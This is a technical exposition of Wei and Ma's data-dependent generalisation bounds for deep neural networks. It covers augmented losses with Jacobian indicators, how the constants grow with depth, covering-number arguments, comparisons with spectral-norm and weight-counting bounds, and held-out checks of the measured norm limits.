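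$$\tilde\kappa_{V_i}=\underbrace{3\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j\,\kappa_{j\leftarrow i+1}}_{\text{through the loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{18\sum_{1\le a\le b\le k}\ \sum_{m=\max(i+1,\,a)}^{b}\frac{\beta_m\;\kappa_{m-1\leftarrow i+1}\;\kappa_{b\leftarrow m+1}\;\kappa_{m-1\leftarrow a}}{\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}}}_{\text{through the indicators}}.$$

For the Jacobian node $J_i$ it is

$$\tilde\kappa_{J_i}=\sum_{a\le i\le b}\frac{4\,\kappa_{b\leftarrow i+1}\;\kappa_{i-1\leftarrow a}}{\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}}.$$

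A threshold for an empty stretch, such as $\kappa_{i\leftarrow i+1}$, counts as 1.

The part labelled "through the loss" measures how much a change in layer $i$ can affect the original loss. The change grows by a factor of at most about $\kappa_{j\leftarrow i+1}$ by the time it reaches layer $j$, and the loss changes at rate $c_j$ in response. With the ramp loss, only the last layer counts, and $c_k=1/\gamma$. Wei and Ma multiply the limits on hidden-layer norms into the loss before adding the Jacobian limits, which raises each $c_j$ by at most $1/s_j$.

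The part labelled "through the indicators" adds up all the ways a change in layer $i$ can affect a Jacobian indicator. The numerator follows the route described above, in which the change reaches layer $m$, magnified by up to $\kappa_{m-1\leftarrow i+1}$, and alters that layer's Jacobian at rate $\beta_m$. The Jacobians on either side then magnify the result by up to $\kappa_{b\leftarrow m+1}$ and $\kappa_{m-1\leftarrow a}$. The denominator appears because an indicator with threshold $\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}$ falls at rate $1/\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}$.

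The formula for $\tilde\kappa_{J_i}$ is simpler because it measures what happens if a Jacobian node changes directly. No layer values change, so $\beta_m$ does not appear. Only stretches that contain layer $i$ are affected, and the Jacobians on either side magnify the change.

Each term in these constants has at most three thresholds in its numerator, however deep the network is, and none of the constants contains a product of all the layers' norms.

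### The proof

The proof for a layer node compares the augmented loss at two nearby values, $v$ and $v+\nu$, of the released node. The loss is a product of many factors, so Wei and Ma change one factor at a time. For three factors the identity is

$$p_1p_2p_3-q_1q_2q_3=(p_1-q_1)p_2p_3+q_1(p_2-q_2)p_3+q_1q_2(p_3-q_3).$$

The sum on the right telescopes, leaving only the first and last products. Each term contains the change in only one factor, and the other factors lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot enlarge that change.

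If that factor is the indicator for the stretch from $a$ to $b$, it changes by at most $1/\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}$ times the change in the stretch's Jacobian. That Jacobian is itself a product of single-layer Jacobians, so the same trick applies again:

$$J_{b\leftarrow a}(v)-J_{b\leftarrow a}(v+\nu)=\sum_{m}J_{b\leftarrow m+1}(v+\nu)\,\big[J_m(v)-J_m(v+\nu)\big]\,J_{m-1\leftarrow a}(v).$$

Here $m$ runs over the layers of the stretch that come after layer $i$, since the earlier ones do not change. The bracket is at most $\beta_m$ times how far the input of layer $m$ moves, which for a small step is at most about $\|J_{m-1\leftarrow i+1}(v)\|\,\|\nu\|$. The result has the same form as the theorem's formula, but with actual Jacobian norms in place of thresholds. The argument so far does not prevent these norms from being very large at an arbitrary $v$.

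If all three norms in a term are at most twice their thresholds, we can bound each by twice its threshold. If any norm is larger, its indicator is 0, and so is the term it multiplies. The loss is constant at 1 wherever a norm exceeds twice its threshold, so steepness in one stretch can never affect another stretch's indicator.

This works only if the indicator that should be 0 is still evaluated at $v$, where the norm is large, and not yet at $v+\nu$. Wei and Ma guarantee this by ordering the factors by the layer where their stretches end, with the shortest first among those that share an end. All three stretches that matter for the one from $a$ to $b$ come before it, and in its term every earlier indicator is evaluated at $v$.

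The change in the original loss works the same way. A change in layer $i$ moves layer $j$ by at most about $\|J_{j\leftarrow i+1}\|\,\|\nu\|$, and the indicator for that stretch makes the term zero if $\|J_{j\leftarrow i+1}\|$ exceeds $2\kappa_{j\leftarrow i+1}$. For a Jacobian node, the stretch's Jacobian has the form $A\,J_i\,B$, with $A$ and $B$ fixed. If both $\|A\|$ and $\|B\|$ are within twice their thresholds, we get the factor $2\times2=4$ in the formula. Otherwise, the output is constant in $J_i$.

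The argument so far covers only small steps, because a long step could carry the network from a flat region into a steep one. But the bound holds around every $v$, so we can divide a long step into short ones and add up their changes. How short they must be depends on how fast the Jacobians can change in the worst case, which may be exponential in depth. Shorter steps increase the number of steps but not their total length, so the exponential quantity does not appear in the final bound.

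The factors 3 and 18 include slack to cover the error from steps of finite length. Since the steps can be as short as we like, the same argument gives 2 and 8 instead.

### What the activations and thresholds must satisfy

The theorem is useless if any $\beta_m$ is infinite. Weight matrices have $\beta_m=0$, so only the activations contribute. The slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most about 0.77. A ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so a tiny change in a layer can alter the Jacobian greatly, and ReLU networks need a further limit that keeps the ReLUs' inputs away from zero. Networks with smooth activations still need the limits on the Jacobians, as the figure of 523,776 shows, because these limits stop the effects of curvature from multiplying through the layers.

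Small thresholds can also make the constants large, because the threshold for a whole stretch of layers appears in the denominator. If the layers before and after an activation each have a threshold of 1 but the stretch containing all of them has a threshold of 0.001, the ratio is 1,000. This happens when layers nearly cancel one another, or when an activation is almost flat at the training inputs. The constants are therefore polynomial in the thresholds and their reciprocals, although Wei and Ma describe them only as polynomial in the thresholds. If some stretch had a Jacobian of exactly zero on all the training data, its threshold would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so Wei and Ma add a small positive amount to every measured maximum.

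Raising a threshold above the training maximum is allowed. A larger $\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}$ reduces the terms where it is the denominator, but increases those where it is in the numerator for some longer stretch.

In the tanh network, for example, the thresholds for the four stretches that contain the tanh are between 0.071 and 0.283. Without the limits on hidden-layer norms, the theorem gives a constant of about 785 for $V_1$, nearly all of it from the indicators. The steepest slope of the augmented loss in $V_1$ is actually about 7.8, so the theorem overestimates it by a factor of about 100.

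Making a network flatter does not remove this overhead. The Jacobian norm of a stretch is at most the product of the norms of its parts. So if the thresholds equal the training maxima and the activation's slope is at most 1, the product $\kappa_{b\leftarrow m+1}\,\kappa_{m-1\leftarrow a}$ is at least $\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}$. The ratio of the product to $\kappa_{b\leftarrow a}$ is therefore at least 1, and each stretch containing the activation adds to the overhead.

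### How fast the constants grow with depth

We can see how the theorem's bound depends on depth by counting its terms. A network with $r$ weight matrices has $2r-1$ layers when we count the $r-1$ activations separately. If every Jacobian threshold is 1 and each activation has $\beta_m=1$, then every term in the indicator part is 1, so we only need to count them.

For the first layer, each term consists of an activation and a stretch that contains it. The activation after the $p$-th matrix is layer $2p$. A stretch containing it can start at any of $2p$ layers and end at any of $2r-2p$. The indicator part is therefore

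$$18\sum_{p=1}^{r-1}2p\,(2r-2p)=12\,(r^3-r).$$

At $r=10$ this is 11,880, and the other constants are much smaller, so almost all of the total comes from the activations' curvature. If the margin and all the hidden-layer thresholds are also 1, the loss part for the first layer is 30, and the largest constant for any weight matrix's Jacobian node is 396.

For a rough comparison, the product of ten spectral norms of 2 is $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

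| Weight matrices | Indicator part, $12(r^3-r)$ | Product of norms, $2^r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,440 | 32 |
| 10 | 11,880 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 40,320 | 32,768 |
| 16 | 48,960 | 65,536 |
| 20 | 95,760 | about 1.05 million |
| 50 | about 1.5 million | about $10^{15}$ |

The polynomial is smaller than the exponential only from 16 weight matrices on. Using 8 in place of 18 moves this crossover to 14. The two columns describe slightly different networks, since a single weight matrix of norm 2 is a stretch with a Jacobian norm of 2. If we set the thresholds for single matrices to 2 and keep the rest at 1, the figure for ten matrices rises to 15,282 and the crossover stays at 16. We also assume that the longer stretches have Jacobian norms near 1 at the training inputs. If those norms grow exponentially with depth, so do the theorem's constants.

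Much of the cubic growth comes from multiplying the indicators together, because the slopes of factors in a product add up. The earlier variant that takes a maximum avoids this, since the maximum of several functions changes by no more than the function that changes most. The maximum is also constant at 1 once any quantity reaches twice its limit, so the same case split works. The sum over stretches is then replaced by the largest value for a single stretch, which contains at most $r-1$ activations. Under the same assumptions, the indicator part falls from $12(r^3-r)$ to $18(r-1)$, or 162 at $r=10$, well below 1,024. The poor result at moderate depth is therefore partly due to the choice of formula.

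### Networks that are not simple chains

The theorem applies to chains, in which each layer takes its values only from the one before. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, also receive a new input at each step. Wei and Ma handle them by adding a node for each of these inputs after its multiplication by a weight matrix, and releasing those nodes first. With their values held fixed, the rest of the network is an ordinary chain, so the theorem applies to it. Each multiplied input is added to the hidden values before the activation, so the loss has the same Lipschitz constant with respect to either.

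Residual networks, which include most deep image classifiers, need a modified construction. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a layer inside the block no longer determines everything that follows. Wei and Ma note that their theorem does not strictly cover such networks and that a slight change to the augmentation would fix this, but they omit the details. One way to fix it is to treat each block as a single layer, since the block's output does determine everything after it. For a block that computes $x+W_2\phi(W_1x)$, the rate $\beta_m$ then depends on the weights as well as the activation, and can be as large as the activation's rate times $\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|^2$. The bound therefore includes some spectral norms again, but they multiply only within a block, not across the whole network.

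## What does this prove about error on new data?

The augmented loss leads to a bound on test error through a chain of inequalities. With $\ell$ for the ramp loss and $\tilde\ell$ for the augmented loss, the chain is

$$\text{error rate}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\tilde\ell]\;\le\;\text{average}_{\text{train}}[\tilde\ell]+\text{gap}\;=\;\text{average}_{\text{train}}[\ell]+\text{gap}.$$

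The first inequality holds because the ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss. As shown earlier, the augmented loss is never below the original loss, which gives the second inequality. The two losses are also equal on the training data, which gives the final equality. The only statistical step is bounding the gap, and it uses the controlled Lipschitz constants. Wei and Ma set $\gamma$ to the smallest margin on the training set, which they assume is positive. The training loss is then 0, so the gap alone bounds the error rate.

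### Rademacher complexity

Training uses the data to choose a network, so a bound on that network's gap has to hold for every network that could have been chosen. Wei and Ma fix the thresholds and a class of networks, limiting how far each weight matrix may lie from a reference matrix. Each network in the class then has one augmented loss. A network in the class can have very large Jacobians, but its augmented loss is 1 at every input where they exceed twice their thresholds.

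The size of a class $\mathcal{L}$ of losses enters the bound through its Rademacher complexity on the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal{L})=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\Big[\sup_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,l(x_i)\Big].$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is set to $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin flip. In each round of flips, we pick the loss in the class that best matches the signs, and the score is the average match over many rounds. A class with only one loss scores 0, since we cannot choose a different loss to match the signs. If the class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the data, we can pick the loss that is 1 exactly where the coin is $+1$, and the score is 1/2.

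Coin flips are relevant because of a thought experiment with a second sample of $n$ examples. The gap is roughly the difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples flips the sign of one term in that difference and leaves all probabilities unchanged, so we may decide each swap by a coin. A class that cannot match random signs therefore cannot have a large gap. In its standard form, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every loss in the class has a gap of at most

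$$2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal{L})+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about 0.022. A class that can produce every pattern has $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n=1$, so the bound is useless.

Luo and colleagues summarise the textbook connection to Lipschitz constants by saying that the generalisation gap scales with the Rademacher complexity, which scales with the largest Lipschitz constant in the class. Both relations are actually upper bounds. Because the second bound depends on the largest constant in the class, it isn't enough for the trained network to be well behaved on its own data.

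### From covering numbers to Rademacher complexity

For a finite class of $N$ losses with values between 0 and 1, the Rademacher complexity on $n$ examples is at most $\sqrt{2\log N/n}$. For a million losses and 50,000 examples, it is at most 0.024. The bound depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, which is why the theorems that follow bound logarithms of covering numbers.

We can replace an infinite class with a finite list that contains a loss within $\varepsilon$ of every loss in the class, then add $\varepsilon$ for the error. We measure distance by the root-mean-square difference on the training inputs, so the approximations have to be good only at those $n$ points. For a norm-based class such as this one, the logarithm of the covering number (the size of the smallest such list) typically has the form $\beta^2/\varepsilon^2$ for some constant $\beta$. Ignoring small constants, the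 total is then $\varepsilon+\beta/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, and the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives $2\sqrt{\beta/\sqrt n}$, which shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$.

Dudley's entropy integral does better by combining lists of many accuracies. It starts with a coarse approximation and corrects it in steps. The corrections get smaller as the lists get longer, so the long lists contribute little. Wei and Ma state the result, without its constants, as

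$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal{L})\;\le\;\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big(\alpha+\int_\alpha^\infty\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{n}}\;d\varepsilon\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)$ is the covering number at accuracy $\varepsilon$. The integral can stop at 1, because losses between 0 and 1 are all within 1 of one another. With $\log\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)=\beta^2/\varepsilon^2$ it gives $\alpha+(\beta/\sqrt n)\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about $\beta/\sqrt n$ apart from a logarithm. If $\beta/\sqrt n=0.01$, a single list gives 0.2 and Dudley's integral gives 0.056.

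### Covering a chain of layers

The remaining task is to find $\beta$ for a deep network. Wei and Ma begin with a lemma, their Lemma 4.1, that distils the earlier argument of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. Suppose the network is a chain of layers $f_1,\dots,f_k$ followed by a loss $\ell$, with each $f_i$ drawn from a class $\mathcal{F}_i$. Suppose also that the values after layer $i$ have length at most $s_i$, and that everything after layer $i$, including the loss, has Lipschitz constant at most $\kappa_i$. Then for any accuracies $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k$,

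$$\log\mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k\kappa_i\varepsilon_i,\ \mathcal{L}\Big)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^k\log\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon_i,\mathcal{F}_i,s_{i-1}).$$

The last argument on the right records how long the inputs to the layer may be.

For two layers, the proof starts with a list of, say, 1,000 candidates for the first layer, chosen so that every permitted first layer is within $\varepsilon_1$ of a candidate on the training inputs. We then run the training inputs through each candidate and list 1,000 candidates for the second layer, so that every permitted second layer is within $\varepsilon_2$ of one of them on the resulting hidden values. The list sizes multiply to give at most a million pairs, so their logarithms add. Replacing the first layer with a nearby candidate changes the loss by at most $\kappa_1\varepsilon_1$, and replacing the second adds at most $\kappa_2\varepsilon_2$.

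For an ordinary loss, the only general bounds on $\kappa_i$ and $s_i$ contain the products of the later and earlier layers' spectral norms, respectively.

### Covering the augmented loss

The output rule of the augmented loss also uses the Jacobians of every layer, so the loss isn't a chain. Theorem 5.3 extends the lemma to computational graphs. If each internal node $V$ has a release-Lipschitz constant $\kappa_V$, the log covering number of the whole graph is at most the sum of the log covering numbers of the individual nodes' rules, at a total error of $\sum_V\kappa_V\varepsilon_V$ plus the error in the output rule. The proof releases one node at a time, by induction. Once an approximation replaces a node's rule, the node acts as an extra input to a smaller graph.

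The theorem also requires the output to be constant whenever the norm of a released node's value is too large. An approximate first layer can produce hidden values with larger norms than the list's specification covers, and the candidates for the next layer have no guarantee on those values. If the output there is the same constant for every network, we can use that constant with no approximation error. The limits on hidden-layer norms satisfy this condition, since the augmented loss is 1 once a norm reaches twice its threshold. The lists therefore have to handle hidden values with norms up to twice the threshold, which adds only a constant factor.

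The activations and the output rule are fixed, so they need no lists. Only the weight matrices vary. Each matrix needs two lists because it acts on the hidden values and is also the Jacobian of its own layer.

For the matrix as a Jacobian, Wei and Ma measure its distance from a reference matrix by the sum of the absolute values of the entries, written $\|\cdot\|_{1,1}$. Suppose this distance is at most $b$. We can approximate the difference by drawing $k$ of its entries at random, with larger entries more likely, and averaging $k$ matrices that each have a single non-zero entry of size $b$. The typical error is at most $b/\sqrt k$, so $k=b^2/\varepsilon^2$ draws suffice. For a matrix with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, each draw has $2d_1d_2$ possible outcomes, counting signs, so the logarithm of the list's length is about

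$$\frac{b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log(2d_1d_2).$$

For the matrix acting on hidden values of length at most $t$, a similar argument gives $\frac{2a^2t^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log(2d_1d_2)$. Here $a$ bounds $\|W^\top-A^\top\|_{2,1}$, the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W-A$, where $A$ is the reference matrix. The layer widths appear only in the logarithm, which is about 13 for a 512-by-512 matrix and grows by about 1.4 when both dimensions double.

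We can still choose how accurate each list should be. Layers whose errors grow a lot deserve finer lists, but a finer list is longer. If list $i$ has a log-length of $\beta_i^2/\varepsilon_i^2$ and its errors grow by $\kappa_i$, the best division of a total error $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\log\mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sum_i(\kappa_i\beta_i)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

The powers $2/3$ and $3/2$ in the final bounds come from the square root of this cube. If the sum has $r$ equal terms, the result is $r^{3/2}$ times a single term.

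### Paying for thresholds that come from the data

Everything so far assumes thresholds fixed in advance. The doubling grids described earlier remove that assumption but loosen the bound by an amount we can now calculate. We number the values in each grid $0,1,2,\dots$. Wei and Ma give each combination of values a share of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. The share is $\delta$ divided by $2^{m+1}$ once for each grid, where $m$ is the number of the value chosen from that grid. Since $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots=1$, the shares add up to $\delta$. The bound for one combination then contains $\log(1/\delta)$ plus about $0.69(m+1)$ for each grid.

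A network with twenty weight matrices needs 821 grids: 760 for the thresholds counted earlier, one for the margin, twenty for the spectral norms, and forty for the distances from reference matrices, two per weight matrix. If every value used were the fourth in its grid, the sum would be about 2,280, and with 50,000 examples the term $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ would grow to about 0.21, a substantial error rate before the main part of the bound is added. Using one shared limit for all the Jacobian norms and another for all the hidden-layer norms would leave 43 grids and, by the same calculation, reduce the added term to about 0.05.

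### The bound

Wei and Ma's Theorem 1.1 uses shared limits. Let $r$ be the number of weight matrices, $\gamma$ the smallest margin on the training data, $t$ the largest length of any training input or hidden layer on that data, and $\sigma$ the largest interlayer Jacobian norm on it, with $t$ and $\sigma$ at least 1. For a smooth activation whose slope is at most 1 and changes at a bounded rate, the error rate on new data is, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and leaving out constants and logarithms, at most

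$$\frac{\Big(\dfrac{\sigma}{\gamma}+r^3\sigma^2\Big)\,t\,\Big(1+\sum_i\|W_i^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+r^2\sigma\,\Big(1+\sum_i\|W_i\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}\;+\;r\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The term $\sigma/\gamma$ measures how much an error in a layer changes the ramp loss through its effect on the margin. The term $r^3\sigma^2$ comes from the indicators. Its factor $r^3$ is the cubic count of stretches and activations from the previous section. With all thresholds equal to $\sigma$, its factor $\sigma^2$ is the product of three thresholds divided by a fourth. In the term $r^2\sigma$, the factor $r^2$ counts the stretches that contain a given matrix, and $\sigma$ is the product of two thresholds divided by a third.

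Theorem 7.1 keeps the individual norms:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^r\big(K_i\,t_{i-1}\,a_i\big)^{2/3}+\big(K_i'\,b_i\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\;r\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $t_{i-1}$ is the largest length of the vector that enters $W_i$ on the training data. The distances are $a_i=\|W_i^\top-A_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ and $b_i=\|W_i-B_i\|_{1,1}$, for reference matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ chosen before training. $K_i$ is the release-Lipschitz constant $\tilde\kappa$ of the previous section for the values that $W_i$ produces, and $K_i'$ is the one for its Jacobian. Both use the measured training maxima as thresholds and omit numerical factors. The leading part of $K_i$ is $\sigma_{\text{out}\leftarrow i}/\gamma$, where $\sigma_{\text{out}\leftarrow i}$ is the largest norm, on the training data, of the Jacobian from the values that $W_i$ produces to the network's output. The rest of $K_i$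 comes from the indicators.

The longer formula is less sensitive to the rescaling described earlier, in which we multiply the last weight matrix by ten. In Theorem 7.1, with reference matrices of zero, the margin, the last matrix's distances and the Jacobians into the output all grow together and cancel. In Theorem 1.1, $\sigma$ can also grow tenfold, in which case $r^3\sigma^2$ grows a hundredfold and nothing offsets it.

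Reference matrices matter because the norms $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ and $\|\cdot\|_{1,1}$ are much larger than the spectral norm. A 512-by-512 matrix of random entries with rows of length about 1 has a spectral norm of about 2, but the lengths of its rows add up to about 512, and the absolute values of its entries add up to about 9,200. If we take the initial weights as the reference, only the change during training counts toward these norms. Wei and Ma's bound does not depend explicitly on width, but they note that these norms avoid growing with width only if the change is sparse, meaning that training leaves most weights unchanged.

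### Comparison with the product of norms

The older spectral-norm bound has the same form as the leading part of Theorem 7.1, so we can compare them matrix by matrix. With inputs of length at most $B$, the contributions of $W_i$ are

$$\underbrace{B\prod_{j<i}\|W_j\|}_{\text{earlier layers}}\cdot a_i\cdot\underbrace{\prod_{j>i}\|W_j\|}_{\text{later layers}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{i-1}\cdot a_i\cdot\sigma_{\text{out}\leftarrow i}.$$

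The new bound replaces the product over the earlier layers with a measured hidden-layer norm, and the product over the later layers with a measured Jacobian norm. Neither norm can be larger than the product it replaces if the activation maps zero to zero and has slope at most 1. The lower bounds described earlier do not rule out such a bound, because it also uses norms measured on the data.

The indicators add terms that the older bound doesn't have. The table shows how much they matter in a favourable case, where every weight matrix has spectral norm 2 but every longer stretch has a Jacobian norm of only 1 on the training data. The margin, the input length, the hidden-layer norms, the activation's rate of change of slope and all the distances $a_i$ and $b_i$ also equal 1. The table gives the number of training examples needed to bring each bound below an error rate of 1, ignoring constants,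 logarithms and the term with $\delta$. The last column uses a bound based on the number of weights. According to *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, the tightest bounds of that kind scale like $\sqrt{pL/n}$ for $p$ weights in $L$ layers.

| Weight matrices | Product of norms | Theorem 7.1 | Counting weights, width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 260 million | 320 million | 26 million |
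| 20 | $2\times10^{15}$ | $10^{11}$ | 100 million |

With ten matrices, the two norm-based bounds are about equal. With twenty, Theorem 7.1 needs roughly 20,000 times fewer examples, so the exponential growth is gone. But it still needs $10^{11}$ examples, far more than any image dataset contains, and counting weights gives a better bound until the layers are about 16,000 units wide. Counting weights also avoids exponential dependence on depth, so avoiding it is not enough to make a bound an improvement. The advantage of Theorem 7.1 is that it avoids this dependence when the measured norms are moderate and also has no explicit dependence on width.

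It also offers this only if the Jacobian norms on the training data are moderate. A NeurIPS reviewer of Wei and Ma's paper named this as their only concern and suggested finding cases where the norms are provably small. The theorem applies to any network with a positive margin, but if the measured norms grow exponentially with depth, so does the bound.

Another reviewer asked for a more prominent warning that the improvement holds only for smooth activations. For ReLU networks, Wei and Ma sketch a variant in which the curvature terms disappear, because a ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero. This bound instead contains Jacobian norms divided by the smallest absolute value of any ReLU's input, over all units in a layer and all training examples. A layer of 512 units has 25.6 million such inputs on 50,000 images. If these follow a standard bell curve, the smallest absolute value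 is typically about 0.00000005, and dividing by it multiplies the term by about 20 million. Nagarajan and Kolter's bound for ReLU networks has the same weakness.

### Recurrent networks

The depth of a recurrent network is the length of its sequence, so products of norms grow especially fast. If the matrix $W$ that the network applies at every step has norm 1.5, the product over 100 steps is about $4\times10^{17}$. Wei and Ma prove a bound that is polynomial in the number of steps and in the same measured norms. Earlier bounds for recurrent networks either depended on the number of parameters or grew exponentially with the number of steps.

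The polynomial can be larger than the product. At norm 1.1, the product over 100 steps is about 14,000, whereas the cubic count from the indicators is close to 700,000. Part of the excess arises because the proof covers a larger class, in which every step may use a different matrix. The bound therefore counts $W$ once per step, even though the steps share it.

### Loss function augmentation with limits on activations only

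Later theory uses the device under the name "loss function augmentation", usually in a reduced form that limits hidden-layer norms and leaves the Jacobians alone. Hieu and colleagues apply it to contrastive learning, where a network $f$ turns each input into a vector called its representation. A training example consists of an input $x$, a similar input $x^+$ and several dissimilar inputs $x^-$, and the loss depends on the products

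$$f(x)^\top\big(f(x^+)-f(x^-)\big).$$

The output appears twice in each product, so an error in one factor is multiplied by the size of the other. The general bounds on the error and on the size both contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, so the basic bound of Hieu and colleagues contains the square of that product. For ten layers of spectral norm 2, this square is about a million.

Limiting the length of the representations to $R$ bounds the other factor by a constant times $R$, so the square falls to $R$ times a single product, or $1024R$ in the example. A further theorem limits the norms of all the hidden layers. Layer $l$'s contribution then contains the measured norm of its inputs and the spectral norms of only the layers after it.

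*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* makes the same exchange in a different setting. It studies networks whose weight matrices have approximately low rank, meaning that most of their action takes place in a few directions. For exactly low-rank matrices, the number of examples needed grows like the width times the rank, where a plain weight count gives the width squared. For approximately low-rank matrices, a number $p$ between 0 and 2, which can differ between layers and be chosen after training, sets the balance between counting weights and measuring norms. If the activations have slope at most 1, augmentation changes one factor in layer $l$'s contribution:

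$$\Big(B\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\Big(t_{l-1}\prod_{i=l}^{L}\|W_i\|\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}},$$

with $t_{l-1}$ taken as at least 1. At $p=0$ the exponent is 0, so the factor disappears and augmentation has almost nothing to improve. At $p=2$ the exponent is 1 and the whole product counts.

The reduced form doesn't limit Jacobians, so a twenty-layer network needs about twenty thresholds instead of hundreds. The proofs don't need a second list for each matrix, and they cover ReLU networks directly. The terms that grew like $r^3$ also disappear.

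The limits can also depend on the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to many patches of an image, and the rank-sparse bounds for such layers use the length of the longest patch. If the values in a 28-by-28 image are about equal in size, a 3-by-3 patch is about a ninth as long as the whole image.

The reduced form weakens the exponential dependence on depth but does not remove it, because the spectral norms of the later layers remain. TheDIFFERENCE it makes varies by layer. Take twenty layers of spectral norm 2, with the input length and all measured hidden-layer norms equal to 1, and $p=2$. Augmentation reduces the factor from about a million to 2 for the last layer and to 1,024 for the eleventh, but does not change it for the first. If the layers are otherwise alike, the sum over all twenty falls by a factor of only about ten, because the first few layers dominate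 it. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* describes the numerical gains as often substantial, but states that the bounds remain uninformative for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves a bound that combines a hidden layer's values on the training inputs with their average behaviour over the population of inputs. These quantities enter through expressions like $\log(1+x)$, and since $\log(1+x)\le x$, the paper can recover a spectral-norm bound by replacing each logarithm with $x$. That replacement can make the bound much looser, since at $x=1000$ the logarithm is about 6.9. In one example with a parameter $t$, the original bound shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt t\,e^{-2t}$, whereas the leading spectral-norm term shrinks only like $e^{-t}$, up to logarithms. However, we cannot measure the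 population average on the training set, and replacing it with observed values requires an additional condition on the network.

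## Do limits measured on the training data hold for new inputs?

Limits measured on the training data hold to within a factor of two for most new inputs from the same distribution, if the sample is large enough. They may not hold for inputs that someone chooses deliberately.

### Setting the original loss to zero

The direct argument is a short consequence of Wei and Ma's definitions. Take the augmented loss and set the original loss to 0 at every input. This leaves

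$$v(x)=1-P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the product of the soft indicators. On the training data every indicator is 1, so $v$ is 0. At any input where some norm reaches twice its threshold, that norm's indicator is 0, so $v$ is 1. Since $v$ is never negative, its expected value is at least the share of inputs where it equals 1. Hence

$$\Pr_{\text{new}}\big[\text{some norm}\ge 2\times\text{its threshold}\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[v]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[v]-\text{average}_{\text{train}}[v].$$

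The right-hand side is a generalisation gap. The previous section's bound applies to it because a loss that is always 0 satisfies all the theorem's conditions.

The same reasoning gives a looser limit for smaller excesses. If a norm is at least $1+s$ times its threshold, with $s$ between 0 and 1, then $v$ is at least $s$, so the share of such inputs is at most the gap divided by $s$. With a gap of 0.05, at most 5 per cent of new inputs have a norm that reaches twice its threshold, at most 10 per cent have one that reaches 1.5 times, and at most half have one that reaches 1.1 times. The limit is not useful for norms only just above their thresholds.

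Because labels do not appear in $v$, the result also covers networks that misclassify some of their training examples, and the term $\sigma/\gamma$, which came from the margin, drops out of the bound. We could also measure the thresholds on a larger pool of unlabelled inputs from the same distribution. With 5 million inputs instead of 50,000, the factor $1/\sqrt n$ is ten times smaller, but the largest norms in the pool, and so the thresholds, may be higher.

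This result already follows from the ordinary augmented loss, which is at least 1 wherever the network errs and exactly 1 wherever a norm is at least twice its threshold. Wei and Ma's bound on the error rate therefore also bounds the share of new inputs that either are misclassified or have a norm that large.

In practice, the bound on the gap is too weak to give a useful percentage. Most of the bound comes from the indicators, which remain even when the original loss is 0. In the favourable twenty-layer example from the previous section, it would take around $10^{11}$ training inputs to show that at least some new inputs stay within the doubled limits.

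### Counting on held-out inputs

If nobody had fitted the network to the inputs, a much simpler argument would be enough. Among 50,001 randomly drawn inputs, each is equally likely to give the largest value of a particular norm, so the chance that the last one exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 50,001. A twenty-layer network has 760 norms with limits, so the chance that the last input exceeds all the others on at least one of them is at most about 1.5 per cent.

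Training breaks this symmetry because it chooses the weights using 50,000 of those inputs and not the last one. It could in principle make the network flat at exactly those 50,000 inputs. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* describes the problem in terms of bad datasets, meaning datasets on which a given network behaves unusually well. Such datasets are rare for any network fixed in advance, but every dataset could still be bad for the particular network that training produces from it. The bound on the gap rules this out by covering all the networks in the class at once, which is why it is so much larger.

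Inputs kept out of training restore the symmetry. The thesis gives the standard result for error rates, and it applies equally to counting broken limits. With $m$ held-out inputs and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{share of all inputs}\;\le\;\text{share of held-out inputs}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

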